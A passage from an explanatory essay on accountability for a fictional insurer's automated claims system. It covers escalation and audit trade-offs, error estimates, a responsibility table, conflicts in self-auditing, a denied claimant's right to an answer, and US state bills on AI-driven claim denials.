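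The reply is right about who should carry out the reviews, but it doesn't follow that approving a procedure is enough. The directors can have managers or independent auditors examine the systems, then spend their three hours on the few that affect the most people or have changed the most. In half an hour a year on the claims system, even directors without an engineering degree could ask how many errors the latest audit estimated, whether reviewers still overturn any proposals, and who last changed the threshold.

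Checking a system's role would not catch every problem. The insurer's claims system was doing the job the board had approved when it denied the claim for the flooded kitchen, but it had the wrong list. To find a fault like that, the board needs someone to sample the decisions and pass the results to the directors. If the head of claims decides which results the directors see, they may hear only about the claims that went well. They could avoid this by having the auditors report to them directly at least once a year, without the head of claims in the room.

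## A complete assignment of responsibility, worked through

The fictional insurer's board can only ask about errors that somebody has measured. Escalation doesn't measure errors in claims that nobody reads, and after-the-fact audit corrects very few errors. Suppose the insurer has the same eight people do both.

It still escalates 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims, but reviewers now spend 12 minutes on each instead of 16.8. That takes 12,000 minutes and leaves 4,800 for auditing a random 200 of the other 9,000 claims, at 24 minutes each, after the decisions have taken effect.

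With less time, reviewers miss more. Suppose they catch 75% of the 300 errors in the escalated claims, down from 80%. They correct 225 and sign the other 75. The 9,000 unescalated claims contain 200 errors, so the audited sample should contain about four. If the auditors find all four and the insurer corrects them, about 196 remain. Adding the 75 signed errors gives about 271 wrong decisions a week, compared with 260 under escalation alone.

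### What the extra 11 errors buy

Under escalation alone, the insurer would know that its reviewers had overturned 240 proposals, but not that another 200 errors had gone out unread. Nobody could contradict the risk manager if he said that his threshold let through only 20 errors a week.

The audit gives him an error rate to answer for. On average, the auditors find errors in 2.2% of the claims they sample, but one week's result is rough, with a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate) of about one percentage point. If the auditors find four errors in a week, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which means 50 to 450 unseen errors. After three months the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, so if the risk manager had predicted a rate of 1%, the insurer would have good evidence that he was wrong.

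Chaturvedi and colleagues discuss a similar threshold for flagging a language model's statements when its sources don't support them. The best setting depends on how serious false alarms are compared with missed errors, so they call the choice an accountability decision and want the justification recorded. Someone can then use the insurer's audit to compare that justification with the results.

The audit can also find faults that a confidence score misses. Suppose the system is confident about all ten wrong denials that last year's list of exclusions causes each week. The auditors have about a 20% chance of sampling at least one of them in any week, so on average they find the first after five weeks. A look-back could then correct about 50 denials, almost as many errors as the audit had led to over those weeks.

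Some customers would still have a fair complaint. There would be more than 500 extra errors a year, and some would be refusals of valid claims that a reviewer with 16.8 minutes would have paid. The insurer could avoid this by hiring. Keeping the longer reviews and adding the audit would take another 80 hours a week, costing €2,400, and would leave about 256 wrong decisions instead of 271. That is €160 for each error prevented, well below the €420 average cost of a wrong decision in the earlier example. An insurer that can find the staff should hire them, but the rest of this example assumes that it can't.

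### Who does what

Five of the eight things that "human in the loop" leaves out concern the work itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* has a template for describing such work, which covers the overseers' skills, authority, duties and priorities, including when they must act and how they escalate a problem. The insurer might settle the five points like this:

| | 1,000 escalated claims | 200 audited claims | Other 8,800 claims |
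|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A reviewer | An auditor | The risk manager, but not on individual claims |
| When | Before the decision takes effect | Within a week afterwards | When he sets or revises the threshold |
| What silence means | The claim waits | The decision stands | The decision stands |
| What the person may change | The decision | The decision, by reopening the claim | The threshold for future claims |
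| With what information and time | The claim file and the policy itself, for 12 minutes | The same documents and the system's log, for 24 minutes | The audit results, every week |

Reviewers now open the policy itself, so they could catch the mistake in the flooded kitchen claim if the system escalated it.

### Who answers for each kind of error

The other three points are what people answer for, to whom and with what consequences. They depend on the kind of error.

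| Kind of error | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer signed it (75 a week) | The reviewer | Making the checks that 12 minutes allow | The head of claims | The documents she opened and her written reason | Retraining, or discipline if she skipped the checks |
| Nobody saw it (about 196 a week) | The risk manager | The threshold, and how many unseen errors he expected | The head of claims | His record of the threshold and the audit results | A tighter threshold, and loss of the power to set it if he ignored the audit |
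| It came to light late | The head of claims | The delay, and finding and paying everyone else affected | The operations director | The dates of the first wrong decision, first warning, discovery and payment | A deadline for the look-back, and a smaller bonus for missing it |
| The supplier caused it | The supplier | A misleading score, or a limitation it did not disclose | The operations director | Software versions, and a comparison of scores with outcomes | Compensation, or loss of the contract |

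The first two rows account for all 271 errors, and the other two rows overlap with them. If a faulty score leads to an unread denial that nobody discovers for two months, the risk manager, the head of claims and the supplier all have something to explain. As Baum and colleagues argue, one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's.

They also distinguish harm that happens despite reasonable precautions from harm that follows careless ones. A risk manager who chose the threshold on good evidence and acted on the audit results has to explain the 196 errors but doesn't deserve blame for them. If the manager had stopped reading the results, they would deserve blame for what Baum and colleagues call an inspection failure.

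The head of claims answers to the operations director for the total, and for giving reviewers only 12 minutes. This creates a conflict of interest in the first row, because the head of claims also judges the reviewer and could blame her for the results of a bad staffing decision. The reviewer should be able to appeal to the operations director.

The evidence has to show both that people found an error and what they did about it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a chain of records that runs from a system's requirements through its design, tests, approvals and logs to the handling of incidents and changes in policy. If an organisation detects a bad result but has no record of looking for the cause or changing anything, it isn't easy to audit, even with complete performance figures. The insurer could measure a 2.2% error rate every week for a year and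 still have no record of anyone investigating the errors or changing anything in response.

The consequence for the supplier is the hardest to enforce. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a deployer has no authority over the company that provides its underlying model. The deployer can only choose another model, rely on its contract or hope that regulation helps, and they think accountability breaks down most often between deployer and provider. The insurer therefore has to negotiate compensation and access to version records before it signs the contract.

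### Why approvers should not audit their own approvals

The weekly audit covers only claims that nobody has read, but reviewers' approvals need checking too. After review, 7.5% of the decisions on escalated claims are still wrong, more than three times the rate among unread claims. If the auditors read 200 reviewed claims instead for one week each quarter, they should find about 15 errors. The insurer could then estimate that reviewers catch 75% of errors and miss 75 a week.

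If reviewers audited their own approvals, the audit would probably overstate how many errors they catch. Someone who misread a clause may well misread it again, and every error she reported would count against her. If reviewers found only half of the errors in the sample, the insurer would conclude that they catch 86%. The head of claims might then decide that they needed less than 12 minutes. Self-auditing would also hurt careful reviewers, who could hardly defend themselves with audits of their own work.

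The same conflict arises, according to Baum and Laux, whenever one person both runs a process and oversees it.

The insurer can't completely separate reviewing from auditing. Reviewing takes 200 hours a week and auditing takes 80, so five people can review full-time, two can audit full-time, and the eighth can review for 25 hours and audit for ten. That person can safely audit unread claims but should not take part in the quarterly check of approvals.

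A small organisation with nobody to spare can still use small versions of the remedies Baum and Laux suggest: an independent overseer at a higher level and an independent benchmark. For example, if a small insurer's only claims handler decides 40 claims a week and denies four, the managing director could read all four denials in about an hour and a half.

The director may favour denials, though, because they save the firm money. So two small insurers could also swap ten files a month, with customers' details removed, and each decide the other's claims before seeing the original outcome. Ten files are too few to estimate an error rate, but any disagreements would show the handlers where they read a policy differently.

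### A denied claimant asks who decided

Suppose the policyholder with the flooded kitchen receives a denial and asks who decided. The system's confidence was 99%, so nobody read her claim. According to the table, the risk manager answers to the head of claims for this kind of error. That is correct but doesn't help her, because every forum in the table is inside the insurer.

The table therefore needs a rule that applies to every row. The insurer answers to the claimant for the decision itself and must justify it with the evidence of her claim and policy. If the denial was wrong, the insurer pays her, and if it refuses, an ombudsman or a court may be able to make it pay.

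She also needs to know where to send her question. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that this must be clear to victims even when several organisations share liability. The denial letter should give one address, and whoever replies should have the authority to reopen the claim. She shouldn't have to wait while the insurer and its supplier argue about the score.

An honest reply would say that the claims system denied her claim under a flood exclusion, that no employee read the claim first, and that the risk manager answers for the threshold that allowed this. It would also name the person who will now read the claim and give a date. If the insurer had lost the system's log, it would still owe her an answer. Baum and colleagues argue that an affected person's right to demand one does not depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what the system did. Without the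 log, the insurer might have to admit that it doesn't know why the system denied her claim, apologise and pay.

Florida lawmakers considered a bill requiring a person to decide every insurance claim denial. A qualified professional would have had to analyse the claim independently of any AI system, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The insurer would have recorded that person's name and title, the time of the decision and the reasons for it. The denial letter would have given contact details and an identifier in place of the name, and stated that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. The bill died in a Senate committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

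Under that bill, the policyholder would have had a much better answer to the question of who decided her claim, but the decision itself might not have been better. The outdated list was the insurer's own document, and a professional who analysed the claim without AI could have relied on it too.

### Where reasonable organisations differ

Some entries in the table would vary between organisations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a grid of the people involved in an AI system and the stages of its life, but leaves the levels of responsibility blank because they may differ between systems. It says that some combinations, such as developers and statistical modelling, would carry more responsibility in many cases.

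The insurer's biggest choice is whether a denial may go out without a person reading it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions were denials, spending 12 minutes on each would use all the time that reviewers now spend on escalated claims, and nobody would check risky payments. An insurer could reasonably accept this if it judged that a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong payment. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) reports that Florida's bill passed its first House committee by 18 votes to none, but that a business association opposed it.

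In some places the law makes this choice for the insurer, or may soon do so. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four US states passed bills in 2025 to stop health insurers from using AI to deny certain requests. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a proposal to bar AI from making the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The proposal would rule out a denial of the kitchen claim that no one had read. But these state rules may not last. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that the Trump administration has recommended a federal policy that would override many state AI laws.

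Organisations can also disagree about whether to name the reviewer. A name makes it easier to hold her to account, but an angry claimant could use it to find her at home. The Florida bill originally required the name, and a committee replaced it with the identifier. An identifier seems enough if the claimant can use it to reach the person who decided, or someone who can reopen the claim.

The organisation also chooses what consequences reviewers face for mistakes. Discipline may discourage carelessness, but reviewers who fear it may hide their mistakes. An insurer that relies on staff to report problems such as an undated list might reasonably limit the consequence to retraining, unless a reviewer skips the checks on purpose.

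The head of claims could be responsible for the threshold instead of the risk manager. The head of claims controls staffing and can act on the audit results directly, but would be tempted to choose a threshold that fits the existing team. Either arrangement can work if the auditors report to someone else.
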